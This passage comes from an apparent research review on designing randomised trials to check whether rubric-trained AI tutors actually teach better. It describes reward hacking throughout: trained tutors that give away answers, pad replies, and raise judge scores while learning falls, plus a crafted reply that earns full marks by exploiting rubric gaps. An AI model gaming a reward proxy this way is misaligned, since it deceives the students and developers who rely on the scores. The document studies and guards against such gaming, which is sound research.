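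Walker and colleagues conclude similarly cautiously from the whole literature that AI seems more likely to help students who use it to understand material than those who use it to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently. A tool's design can matter, but the evidence doesn't yet show which features do. Some gains lasted up to a week, but no study has established that they last much longer. Students often prefer the AI tool even when it has taught them no more than the alternative, so their approval can't replace a test of what they learned.

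A better rubric score has less value if students rarely use the tutor, and rubric training might itself change how much they use it, though it's unclear in which direction. Eedi's tutors saw pupils lose interest when questioned persistently, whereas Blasco and Charisi found that a Socratic chatbot increased engagement even though students considered it less helpful than a direct one. A rubric that grades single replies can't detect either effect because it doesn't measure whether students keep replying.

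The closest thing to a trial of an optimised tutor is a five-month Python course that Chung and colleagues (2026) taught to 770 high-school students in Taiwan. Every student had the same GPT-4o tutor. For one group, a system trained by reinforcement learning chose the next practice problem using signals from the student's behaviour, while the other group worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. According to Walker and colleagues, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a certification exam taken without help, possibly because the students were more engaged. Automated training can therefore improve part of a tutoring system enough to raise scores on an unaided test. But the training in this study applied only to the choice of problems, not to the tutor's replies, and it did not use a teaching rubric.

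## Designing a trial that can tell the difference

The missing experiment would randomly assign students to versions of one tutor with different amounts of rubric training, then test the students without the tutor. Other trials have already used most parts of this design, including randomisation within classes, delayed tests and comparisons of feedback styles.

### Four versions of one tutor

All four versions would use the same underlying model, teaching prompt, problems and session length.

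| Version | How the developer makes it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Takes the model before any rubric training | Shows how much students learn without the training |
| Midpoint | Saves a copy partway through training | Shows whether learning rises and then falls |
| Fully trained | Trains until the rubric score stops rising | Shows the effect of the whole training |
| Style-matched | Matches the fully trained version's length and tone without using the rubric | Shows whether style alone produces the effect |

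The base version should have the best prompt the developer can write. If its prompt is poor, training might look valuable when a few better instructions would have helped students as much.

Testing a midpoint version as well helps avoid a misleading null result. In the effort model described earlier, students learn as much from the lowest-scoring tutor as from the highest-scoring one, but a quarter more from one that scores in between. In that case, a trial of only the first and last versions would find no difference and miss the best tutor. The developer should choose the midpoint by a rule fixed in advance, such as the first saved copy to reach half the total gain in rubric score.

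The trial includes a style-matched version because tone alone may affect learning. *Scaling, Demonstrating and Personalizing* (Worden and Heffernan, 2026) summarises a trial in which 322 middle-school students received short, long or affective (encouraging) feedback from GPT-4o, or feedback from a model fine-tuned on teachers' comments. Only the affective feedback consistently helped, both on the next problem and on later ones. The other styles helped little or did harm, which the researchers attribute to giving too much away. Rubric training can greatly change the tone and length of replies, and it nearly tripled their length in the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. If a trained tutor teaches better only because it is more encouraging, a developer could get the same gain by adding one line to the prompt.

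To make this version, the developer can have the base model write 16 replies to each message and send the student the one closest to the fully trained tutor's usual length and warmth. This is fairer than padding the base tutor's replies with filler, which would probably make them worse and make the rubric-trained tutor look good by comparison. If the base model rarely writes long enough replies, the developer can fine-tune it on its own longest ones. All four versions should also take equally long to answer, because students in StudentBench sent more messages when replies came faster.

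The developer should then grade the style-matched version on the rubric before recruiting any students. If it scores almost as well as the fully trained version, the rubric mostly measures length and tone.

### Randomising students within a class

The simplest method is for the software to assign students when they log in, as Oreopoulos and colleagues did in Tennessee. Students in the same room, with the same teacher, then use different versions, so a strict teacher or a noisy classroom affects all the versions about equally. Randomising whole classes removes this protection, and randomising classes within each school restores only part of it. In data from four US states, Mulolli et al. found that test scores nearly always varied more between teachers in the same school than between schools.

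Students in the same class can look at each other's screens, which would make the versions seem more alike than they are. Headphones and individual work reduce the problem. Nobody should tell students or teachers which version a student has, and whoever marks the tests should not know either.

The Tennessee trial's use of two topics is also worth copying. Each student practised one topic, chosen at random, and took a test on both a week later. Among students who had to get three answers in a row right, those with the AI tutor scored 40.2% on the main practised question and those without it scored 37.0%, but the two groups did about equally well on the matching question from the other topic. If one group had been more able or more careful, it should have done better on both.

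### What to measure

The main outcome should be an unaided test on unseen questions, taken about a month after the last session, since learning is by definition lasting. The same students should also take an unaided test within a day or two of finishing. The two tests should use matched forms, with the order varied between students as in StudentBench, so that a harder form isn't mistaken for forgetting.

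Measured gains can shrink or appear after a delay. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. Access to the tools raised scores on an immediate unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Essay quality hardly changed while students had the AI, but a week later those who had used it wrote better essays on their own.

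Test supervision also matters. Contractor and Reyes found that students who had been given AI access were more likely to break the rules on the immediate test. The estimated effect was 0.24 when they excluded students whom proctors caught, 0.15 when they excluded students who admitted it, and 0.27 when they excluded only students identified both ways. These estimates span 0.12, so the choice of whom to exclude could easily obscure a difference of 0.10 between two tutors. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) relied mainly on proctored, in-person exams taken with pen and paper, which are safer.

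The transfer test should require students to use the same idea in a different form. A student who practised equations like 3(x + 4) = 27 might have to find the mistake in another student's expansion, or write an expression for the area of a rectangle with sides 3 and x + 4. Adak and colleagues caution that immediate, delayed and transfer tests support different claims, so the trial should report their results separately and not average them.

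Tests also need enough questions. The delayed test in Tennessee had only four, and Oreopoulos and colleagues list the resulting noise as a limitation. If half the variation in test scores is noise, a true effect of 0.10 standard deviations shows up as about 0.07, and the trial needs twice as many students to detect it.

Measures of the tutoring sessions can help explain the results if the developer never used them in training. Two especially useful measures are the share of problems on which students write a step of their own before the tutor helps and the share of conversations in which the tutor gives away the answer. A judge from a different model family should decide whether the tutor gave away the answer, and people should check a sample of those decisions. Neither measure can replace the tests, because a tutor that never helped anyone would score perfectly on both.

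### Why satisfaction and assisted success cannot decide

Assisted success, which is how well students do while they have the tutor, can rise even as students learn less. In the trial in Türkiye, access to the plain GPT-4 chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), but the same students later did worse on the exam.

Students' success during practice can rise with no change in learning. In the Tennessee trial, some students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Among students without the AI tutor, this rule raised the share who did so on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. A week later, students under the rule did no better on the test than those who had been free to move on. Some may have reached three in a row through persistence or luck, and others may have understood the material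 and then forgotten it.

Students' own impressions can understate or overstate how much they learned. Contractor and Reyes found that AI access improved test scores but not students' assessment of how much they knew. In the trial of staged GPT-5 feedback, the students who felt more encouraged and independent scored lower. Many rubrics also reward an encouraging tone, so training a tutor on them in effect trains it to be liked, which makes student satisfaction an even weaker measure of learning.

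### How many students

For a comparison between two versions, with students randomised individually, the standard formula is

students per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For d = 0.10, the answer is about 1,570.

A pre-test reduces this number because it accounts for some of the differences between students. If its correlation with the final test is r, the number is multiplied by 1 − r². With r = 0.7, this factor is 0.51, so about 800 students per version are enough.

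Randomising whole classes increases the number of students a trial needs, because students in the same class tend to have similar results. For classes of m students, the number is multiplied by the variance inflation factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. *BFpack* (2019), a paper on statistical software, applies this factor to pupils grouped in schools. With 25 students in a class and ρ = 0.15, the trial needs 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6 times as many students.

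| Design, for an 80% chance of success | Students per version |
|---|---|
| Effect of 0.10, students randomised individually, no pre-test | 1,570 |
| The same, with a pre-test correlated at 0.7 | 800 |
| Effect of 0.10, whole classes randomised, no pre-test | 7,220 (289 classes) |
| Effect of 0.05, students randomised individually, with the pre-test | 3,200 |

An intraclass correlation of 0.15 is realistic. *A Bayesian Approach to Estimating Effect Sizes in Educational Research* (2025) estimates 0.17 in one study, but with an interval from 0.06 to 0.26, which would put the multiplier between 2.4 and 7.2. A developer who has to randomise classes should therefore plan for a correlation higher than the central estimate.

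Most designs have too little statistical power to tell the difference, as two existing trials illustrate. The trial across 19 universities randomised classes and found that AI tools designed by instructors raised learning by 0.26 standard deviations at class level, with a standard error of 0.12. It detected this effect, but with the same standard error it would have had only about a 13% chance of detecting one of 0.10. The Eedi trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, found that supervised LearnLM had a 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next topic, but could not confirm it. If that is the true difference, a trial would need about three times as much data for an 80% chance of confirming it.

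The table gives sample sizes for a single comparison, but this trial needs four: fully trained against base, fully trained against style-matched, midpoint against base, and fully trained against midpoint. Testing each at the usual 5% level would make at least one false positive too likely. Dividing the 5% equally among the four raises the requirement from 800 to about 1,140 students per version.

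Some of those students will not finish the trial. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) randomised students in English secondary schools to an AI tutor called Medly or to their usual revision. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 30.7% missed the second one four weeks later. If a trial lost students at the same rate, it would have to start with about 1,640 per version, or roughly 6,600 in all.

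A larger sample doesn't correct the bias caused by uneven dropout. Harrison and colleagues lost 33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of the Medly group. If one tutor bored its weaker students and an extra 5.5% of its group dropped out, and those students would have scored one standard deviation below average, the average score of the remaining students would rise by almost 0.06 standard deviations. That is more than half the effect the trial is designed to detect. Adjusting for pre-test scores can correct part of this error, but holding the sessions and tests during lessons is better because students have less opportunity to leave.

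Running sessions in lessons also ensures that students use the tutor. Students who are free to ignore a tutor often do, as Oreopoulos and Low found with Khanmigo. If only half of them used it, an effect of 0.10 on users would shrink to 0.05 across everyone assigned, and the trial would need four times as many students. However, a trial with scheduled sessions measures the effect of working with the tutor, not the effect of merely making it available.

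An effect of 0.10 standard deviations may be optimistic. Assignment to the entire Khanmigo programme had an effect of 0.06 to 0.08, and in the earlier calculation, choosing the top scorer of 16 tutors added at most 0.07. But 0.10 is a defensible target because it is about a quarter of the benefit StudentBench found from having an AI tutor at all. A developer who would value a smaller gain needs a larger trial to detect it.

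### When "no difference" is a finding

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that two tutors teach equally well. Suppose that the fully trained tutor's students score 0.02 standard deviations higher than the base tutor's. With 200 students per version and the pre-test, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.14, which is consistent with a useful gain, no gain or some harm. With 1,140 per version, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.07. Neither result is significant, but only the larger trial rules out a gain of 0.10.

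An equivalence test formalizes this reasoning. Before the trial, the researchers choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They conclude that the tutors are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at 5%, one to rule out a difference above the upper limit and one to rule out a difference below the lower limit. With a margin of 0.10 and no true difference, a trial with about 870 students per version has an 80% chance of establishing equivalence.

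The equivalence margin, the largest difference between the tutors that would still count as equivalent, should be much smaller than the 0.25 standard deviations Northcutt and colleagues used to compare AI with human tutors. Their margin was about two-thirds of the benefit of AI tutoring in their study, so a trained tutor could lose more than half of that benefit and still count as equivalent to the base tutor.

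A trial supports a verdict of rubric gaming if the upper end of the interval for the learning gain is below the margin, the smallest gain that would be worthwhile. The lower end doesn't matter, because harm would count as gaming too. No trial can prove that a gain is exactly zero. A developer who reports gaming should therefore state the margin, because a real gain of 0.03 could fall below it.

If students do equally well with every version of the tutor, it may also be because nothing the tutor wrote made any difference. Students might learn everything from the practice problems, or the test might be too crude to detect better teaching. If the budget allows, a fifth group should practise with worked solutions and no tutor. If the tutored students do better than this group but equally well with every version, tutoring improves scores on this test, but training the tutor on rubrics doesn't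 raise them further.

### Results and verdicts

In every row below, the fully trained tutor has a higher rubric score than the base tutor.

| Results on the unaided tests | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The fully trained tutor's students do better than the base and style-matched groups, immediately and after a month | Training on the rubric improved teaching |
| Any gain over the base tutor is below the margin on both tests | Rubric gaming, as far as the trial can tell |
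| Students do better with the midpoint tutor than with the base tutor, and worse again with the fully trained one | The rubric was useful up to a point, and training went on too long |
| The fully trained tutor's students do better at first, but any gain after a month is below the margin | The training improved short-term performance but not retention |
| The fully trained and style-matched groups both do better than the base group and are equivalent to each other | Length or tone is enough to explain the gain |
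| The interval includes both zero and a worthwhile gain | No verdict, and a larger trial is needed |

The third result is harder to establish than the others because it requires both a rise and a fall. If each is 0.10 and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting each one, its chance of detecting both is about 69%. A developer who mainly wants to know when to stop training should put extra students in the midpoint group, which is part of both comparisons.

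In the fourth result, a gain that is significant on the first test but not a month later has not necessarily faded, though people often make the mistake of concluding that it has. The only difference may be that fewer students took the second test. The researchers should directly estimate how much the gain changed between the two tests.

If we conclude that a tutor gamed the rubric, we still don't know whether the judge or the rubric was at fault. Regrading the conversations with a more careful judge can help settle this.

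### When a rubric score could replace the test

If the trial finds that rubric training improved learning, the developer would probably want to rely on the rubric score next time instead of testing with students again. Medical researchers often face a similar choice because finding out whether patients live longer can take years. They use surrogate endpoints, which are quicker measurements such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of survival.

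The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard in 1989. A valid surrogate is one for which a test of whether a treatment has no effect on the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it has no effect on the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* sets out four criteria, which for a tutor become:

1. The training changes how much students learn.
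2. The training changes the rubric score of their conversations.
3. Students whose conversations score higher learn more, or at least differently, from those whose conversations score lower.
4. Among students whose conversations have the same score, it makes no difference to learning which version they used.

The fourth criterion matters most. It requires that P(learning | score, version) = P(learning | score), so the score must account for the whole effect of the training on learning. The trial can check this by predicting each student's test result from the score of their conversations, then adding the tutor version as a predictor. The version should add almost nothing to the prediction, and an equivalence test is again the right way to show this.

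If training raises a tutor's rubric scores but its students don't learn more, the rubric has failed. Higher-scoring conversations are supposed to go with more learning, so these students must be learning less than the tutor's scores predict.

Even a rubric that passes should be treated with caution, because able students may draw better replies from a tutor and also do better on the test. Score and learning would then be linked even if higher scores did not cause more learning. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the same objection to Prentice's criteria in medicine, which it says ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. The criteria are also very demanding. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Survival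 and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* considers it rarely achievable outside highly controlled settings.

### The surrogate paradox

A score can predict learning well and still fail to show whether a tutor improves it. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate, which is a measure used in place of the outcome, and higher surrogate scores go with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

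The best-known case of a surrogate failing involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients with more irregular beats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and the drugs suppressed the beats. A trial called CAST randomised 1,498 such patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, or to a placebo. The researchers stopped it after following patients for an average of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo. It also argues that doctors were wrong to apply this result later to heart conditions the trial had not covered, so evidence that a surrogate fails can be overgeneralised too.

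The same thing could happen with a tutor. For example, the fully trained version might often include the steps that students should work out for themselves, and the rubric might have no item for this.

| | Base tutor | Fully trained tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Students whose conversations score high | 40% | 90% |
| Pass rate after a high-scoring conversation | 70% | 55% |
| Pass rate after a low-scoring conversation | 50% | 35% |
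| Overall pass rate on the unaided test | 58% | 53% |

With either tutor, students with high-scoring conversations are 20 points more likely to pass. The new tutor raises the share of high-scoring conversations by 50 points, so a developer who had only the base tutor's results would expect the pass rate to rise from 58% to 68%. Instead it falls to 53%, because the new tutor does harm that the score does not measure.

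The paradox can occur even when the treatment has no such side effect. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, reproduce a numerical example about heart drugs. Here are the same numbers with students in place of patients:

| Students | High-scoring conversations, old → new tutor | Pass rate if low-scoring | Pass rate if high-scoring | Overall pass rate, old → new tutor |
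|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% who depend on good tutoring | 98% → 79% | 0% | 98% | 96.0% → 77.4% |
| 70% who hardly need it | 2% → 99% | 98% | 99% | 98.0% → 99.0% |
| Everyone | 30.8% → 93.0% | 68.6% | 98.7% | 97.4% → 92.5% |

The new tutor raises the share of high-scoring conversations by 62 points, and moving everyone from a low-scoring to a high-scoring conversation would raise the pass rate by 30 points. Yet the pass rate falls by 5 points, because the new tutor improves conversations for students who would have passed anyway and worsens them for students who need help. The numbers are extreme, but a template that works for most students but not for those who are stuck would have a similar effect. The trial should therefore report results separately for students with low pre-test scores.

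*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Applied to a tutor, the first is that higher scores go with better learning. The second is that the trained tutor reaches any given score at least as often as the base tutor. The third is that, among conversations with the same score, students of the trained tutor learn at least as much as students of the base tutor. The first example fails the third condition, since 55% is below 70%. Grading alone could not have revealed this, because checking the condition requires test results from students who used the trained tutor.

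Yin and colleagues offer a test that avoids this requirement by assuming that the whole effect of the treatment runs through the surrogate. It needs only the base tutor's results, the new tutor's scores and an estimate of how much a high-scoring conversation improves students' results. To rule out harm in the first example, that improvement would have to exceed 38 points (the 10% of conversations that still score low with the new tutor, plus the 28% of students who passed after a high-scoring conversation with the base tutor). The observed gap is 20 points. Even if all of it were causal, the relationship between score and learning would be too weak to rule out harm, and the data would still be compatible with an 18-point fall in the pass rate.

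A rubric could reasonably replace the unaided test in small, routine comparisons once several trials had shown that gains in rubric score brought the expected gains in learning. Those comparisons would need to involve the same kind of training, similar students, the same judge and scores within the range already tested. A surrogate measure that is valid for one treatment may not be valid for another, so a rubric that worked for comparing prompts could still fail to predict how much students learn from tutors trained with reinforcement learning. The developer would also need to repeat the full trial occasionally, particularly after a large rise in score.

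### Cost, delay and models that change

This trial would be expensive compared with running a judge, but not compared with studies researchers have already run. At the $50 a session that StudentBench paid, 6,600 first sessions and about 4,560 delayed tests would cost roughly $560,000 in payments, before staff and recruitment. Running the model may cost little. Northcutt and colleagues spent between $0.067 and $21.24 per session, depending on the tutor.

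Using schools and existing platforms can reduce the cost of a trial. The Tennessee trial involved more than 6,000 students and took two class periods, one for practice and one for the test. Worden and Heffernan have run randomised trials with about 50,000 students on ASSISTments, a mathematics platform that teachers already use. Each piece of generated help cost around five cents. Those trials mostly compared short explanations and feedback, which are easier to swap than a whole tutor, but the same software could assign students to different versions of a tutor.

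A developer with less money should drop versions of the tutor before cutting the number of students per version. Comparing only the base and fully trained versions would show whether the training helped, though not why, and 800 students per version would be enough if they all finished. Four groups of 200 would probably be too small to show whether the training helped or why.

Delay is a stronger objection, because new models can make the tutors in a study obsolete before the results appear. Northcutt and colleagues give this as one reason they did not measure long-term retention, and Harrison and colleagues call it the problem of the "moving intervention". The model, the interface and the way schools use a tutor can all change during a trial, so a sound result may apply to a product that nobody uses any more.

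The developer can prevent changes during the trial by storing all four versions, with their prompts and settings, and using only those until the last test. This is easy with an open model, but if another company hosts the model, the developer needs an assurance that the company won't alter or withdraw it. The model will still be an older one by the time the results appear, but the trial is mainly meant to test a training procedure. If optimising for a rubric made one tutor worse, there is reason to suspect the same of the next model trained on that rubric until someone tests it. Harrison and colleagues similarly point out that not every software update creates a new intervention, because teaching functions such as diagnostic feedback change more slowly than the models behind them.

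They recommend short randomised trials that schools can repeat with new versions, topics and groups of students. The first trial gives a provisional result, later ones test whether it recurs, and the combined results show how much the effect varies. Five trials with 160 students per version would together be as precise as one trial with 800 per version, if the effect were the same in each. Each trial alone would have only about a 24% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, so a developer should not adopt or abandon a rubric based on a single small trial.

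New versions can also join a trial that is already running, as new tutors did in StudentBench. A fair comparison then uses students assigned to the base tutor during the same weeks, because students who join in May may differ from those who joined in March. Keeping the base tutor in every round requires assigning some students to it each time, but it gives successive versions a common point of comparison. Development can continue during the month before the delayed test, because the developer can release a version provisionally after the immediate test and withdraw it if the delayed test shows that the gain has gone.

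## Choosing what to train on instead

If a rubric fails a check, the developer can train the next tutor on what students go on to do, or keep the rubric and either repair it or optimize the tutor less strongly for it. These options can be combined, and the right mix depends on which check failed and how much data the developer can get from real students.

### Training on students' results

The best evidence for training on students' behaviour comes from a system that wrote nothing to them. In the Python course in Taiwan, reinforcement learning chose only how hard the next practice problem should be, from four levels. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describe the method. After each problem, a language model counted the student's meaningful attempts, ignoring resubmissions that changed only the formatting or a typo.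 The system used these counts to estimate how much effort the student still needed and how quickly that effort was falling. It then simulated the next ten problems for each possible level and picked the level with the highest expected reward:

reward = 1 − 0.25 × |chosen level − suitable level|,

with levels numbered from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). The suitable level rose as the student's estimated effort fell past thresholds that the researchers had set by hand after a pilot study. By their formulas, an ideally matched sequence takes the fastest learner to the hardest level on the third problem and the slowest on the tenth.

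This reward did not include the unaided final exam, which students took only once, at the end of the course. Chung and colleagues therefore trained on a proxy of their own, the match between difficulty and skill, and used the exam to test whether the proxy was good.

In the trial in Taiwan, reinforcement learning apparently worked better than a fixed sequence. The gain was 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.28. Beginners gained 0.22, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023) also found the largest benefit among pupils with the lowest pre-test scores. The Taiwan trial doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary, because a simple rule, such as moving up a level after two quick successes, might have beaten the fixed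 sequence too.

Chung and colleagues also randomised which teaching approach the chatbot's instructions emphasised. This made no meaningful difference to exam scores or engagement, though the choice of problem did have a detectable effect. All the versions withheld answers and kept replies short, so the trial doesn't show that a tutor's style never matters.

It is also much easier to train a system on results when it chooses problems than when it writes replies. It chooses among the same four levels thousands of times, so results accumulate for each level, while a reply to one student's mistake may never be repeated in the same words. The number of attempts is known within minutes, and a system that only picks problems can't raise its reward by giving away an answer. A tutor that writes 30 replies before a single exam has none of these advantages, and you can't tell from the exam score which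 replies helped. Adak and colleagues describe a general trade-off between frequent rewards, which are easy to learn from but easy to game, and delayed outcomes, which reflect student learning more closely but are noisy.

Hints lie somewhere between problems and free conversation. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system on CK-12, a free online platform where staff had written 43,355 pieces of help for 10,210 science questions. When a student answered wrongly, the system showed one piece of help and recorded what the student did next. A multi-armed bandit, a method for finding the best of several options by trying them, picked the help with the best average results for each question. In a live test covering 166,000 practice sessions, students did significantly better with help chosen this way than with help chosen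 at random.

That took 23.8 million requests for help, or about 550 for each piece of help, which is enough to detect a difference of 8 or 9 percentage points between two hints. Schmucker and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that averaged 6.5 results for each piece, in which a bandit algorithm did only slightly better than chance. Most developers would have an amount of data closer to the earlier experiment's.

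The outcomes also measured performance during practice, such as success on the second attempt. Schmucker and colleagues found that the help that worked best for the second attempt was not always the best for later questions, so they chose the training objective separately for each question. A hint that gave away the answer would do very well on second attempts, so results from real students aren't automatically safe to train on.

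A tutor's developer could use the same method for common mistakes. For a student who wrote 3(x + 4) as 3x + 4, teachers might write four ways for the tutor to begin: point to the faulty line, use the area of a rectangle, suggest checking the answer, or work through a similar equation. The software would assign these openings at random and reward each one based on whether students solved a new equation alone the next day. This would train one important decision on something close to learning, but it would leave the rest of the conversation untrained. The developer could use simulated students to get results for the rest, but those results would be only as reliable as the simulation of how real students respond to help.

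### Pushing less hard on the same rubric

A developer without that much data may have to keep the rubric. Rubric dropout, which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Rubric Dropout*, makes a fixed rubric harder to exploit by changing which items count:

1. Before scoring the replies to a prompt, remove a random share of the rubric items, keeping at least three.
2. Score every reply to that prompt on the same remaining items, so that the comparison is fair.
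3. Update the model by ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. Draw a new set of items at the next training step, and always use the full rubric for evaluation.

Dropout adds noise to the score without changing what it rewards on average, and it adds the most noise to replies whose advantage comes from a single heavily weighted item. Suppose each item has a 50% chance of removal. A reply that leads by five points because of one item of weight 5 will keep that lead half the time and lose it otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 2.5. A reply that leads because of five items of weight 1 has the same average lead but a standard deviation of only 1.1. Shortcuts that satisfy one item should therefore spread more slowly than broad improvements. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism. Dropout also has a drawback, since the heavily weighted item might be the one that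 matters most, such as explaining why the 3 multiplies the 4.

Yang, Guo and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions with a cheap judge and had a stronger judge grade them every 20 steps on other questions. These are the stronger judge's scores for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters:

| Items dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
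|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline late in training. But in medicine, dropping 60% of the items resulted in a score of 27.7, lower than in the run without dropout.

The table supports early stopping more strongly than dropout. Early stopping means keeping the saved copy of the model that does best on a held-out measure. Without dropout, the best copy scored 31.2 in medicine and 67.5 in science, higher than either dropout run averaged late in training. Picking the best of about 30 noisy checks inflates its scores slightly, but the gap in science is ten points. Dropout is probably most useful to a developer who can't check often enough to find the peak.

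The medical gains may also be due to chance, because nearly every setting had only one training run. The exception, a smaller model in medicine with 50% dropout, had two. One averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout.

A tutor's developer would need to adapt the method, because the training rubrics in these experiments had almost 30 items on average, while MRBench has eight. If a developer dropped half of a short rubric at each training step, the tutor would go unpenalized for revealing the answer at half of the steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting essential items but haven't tested this. They also recommend dropping near-duplicates together, because if three items reward the same habit and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time.

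Whether early stopping works depends on which measure the developer holds out. In the medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a smaller model of the same family on the same medical rubrics, but checked it against physician-written criteria for whether a reply made the right decision for the patient. Its score on those criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. For a tutor, teachers' blind preferences would therefore be a better held-out measure than a second rubric, and the developer should start collecting them early.

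The same paper tested a penalty for moving away from the starting model (the β in the training objective). The penalty restored the physicians' score only when it was strong enough to keep the model from learning much. Optimizing less strongly for a bad score limits the damage but doesn't fix the score.

### Treating items as minimum requirements

Part of the problem may be how developers add up the rubric items. Under TutorBench's formula, the original reply to the bracket mistake scored 6 out of 13. A reply that met every positive criterion but also revealed that x = 5 would lose 5 points and score 8, so training would favour the reply that gave the answer away.

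A developer can prevent this by making the item a requirement. *CARE* multiplies the ordinary rubric score by 1 if the response respects every safeguard and by 0 if it violates any. The reply that revealed the answer would score zero, however good the rest of it was. Once a tutor meets a requirement, going further doesn't raise its score, so it also has no incentive to overdo a good habit. That matters for habits such as asking for explanations, which Eedi's human tutors sometimes had to stop LearnLM from doing.

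*The Assistance Dilemma* provides evidence that such requirements can make a tutor give away fewer answers when rewarding results alone does not. Its tutors earned a reward when a simulated student improved on a new problem, with the tutor's own messages hidden during the test. A conversation passed only if everything the tutor stated was correct and it didn't hand over the solution. Without these two requirements, the smallest model handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, up from 31%, yet the simulated student's gain hardly changed (0.23, compared with 0.25). Hiding the messages removed the tutor's incentive to give answers away, but only the requirements penalized it for doing so. Each version was trained only once, and 31% is still far too high for a tutor in use.

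Requirements can also apply to groups of items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts each rubric into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the reply meets all of its items. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the points, such as delaying urgent care. The figures are for medical questions:

| Training reward | Items covered | Right decision for the patient |
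|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same items, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping the items without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, while a version with much shorter answers recovered almost none. Even with the best method, the model scored well below its starting point on the physicians' criteria. The groups' points are still added together, so extra material still earns points, and replies grew from about 3,000 characters to 9,800.

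Strict requirements can also hide differences between replies. When the researchers put all the items into one group, every reply received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets, so the training procedure had nothing to compare. A tutor's developer should set few requirements and choose ones that good replies nearly always meet. *REAT* (2026), a framework for mathematics tutors, is less strict because a major failure caps only the score in its own category. For example, a tutor that answers its own question gets at most 2 points out of 4 for support.

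### Repairing the rubric

If the problem is what the rubric leaves out, the developer can look for the gaps before training a model on it. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. One language model writes a response that meets every item but has a serious defect. The rubric judge confirms that the response gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid items intact. This process runs for up to seven rounds.

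Under the six criteria for the bracket mistake, an attacker might explain the rule, praise the correct steps, suggest a final check, rewrite the work down to 3x = 15 and ask, "What is 15 divided by 3?" This reply would score 13 out of 13 without stating that x = 5. The developer could add an item requiring the tutor to leave the faulty line for the student to correct. But that item would also penalise the tutor for giving a full solution to a student who has already failed four times, so the developer should regrade both good and bad replies after each repair.

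Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested their rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. The better response scored higher 70.1% of the time with rubrics written straight from the question, and 77.1% of the time with the repaired ones. The figure was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, which supports having it write out high-scoring replies in full. The repaired rubrics hardly grew longer. Three small models trained on them did better than models trained on other generated rubrics in 13 of 15 comparisons, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

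These were general requests to a chatbot, not tutoring conversations. The method also finds only the faults that its quality judge can detect. A judge that tends to over-explain may not flag over-explaining in a tutor.

The developer can add some faults by hand. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) lists several that lower a tutor's score: doing the calculation for the student, walking through the whole solution at length, giving generic help that ignores the student's work, and answering without any follow-up. Items like these would correct the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical rubrics, which mostly gave credit for what a reply included. They aren't enough on their own, because a tutor that said nothing would have none of these faults.

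Other gaps appear only across a whole conversation. After training, the largest tutor in *The Assistance Dilemma* never asked students to work independently, because the benefit of doing so comes on later problems and each training conversation covered only one. To reward tutors for encouraging independent work, the developer would have to score several problems together. A rubric item might give credit for helping less with the next bracket equation once the student has corrected one alone.

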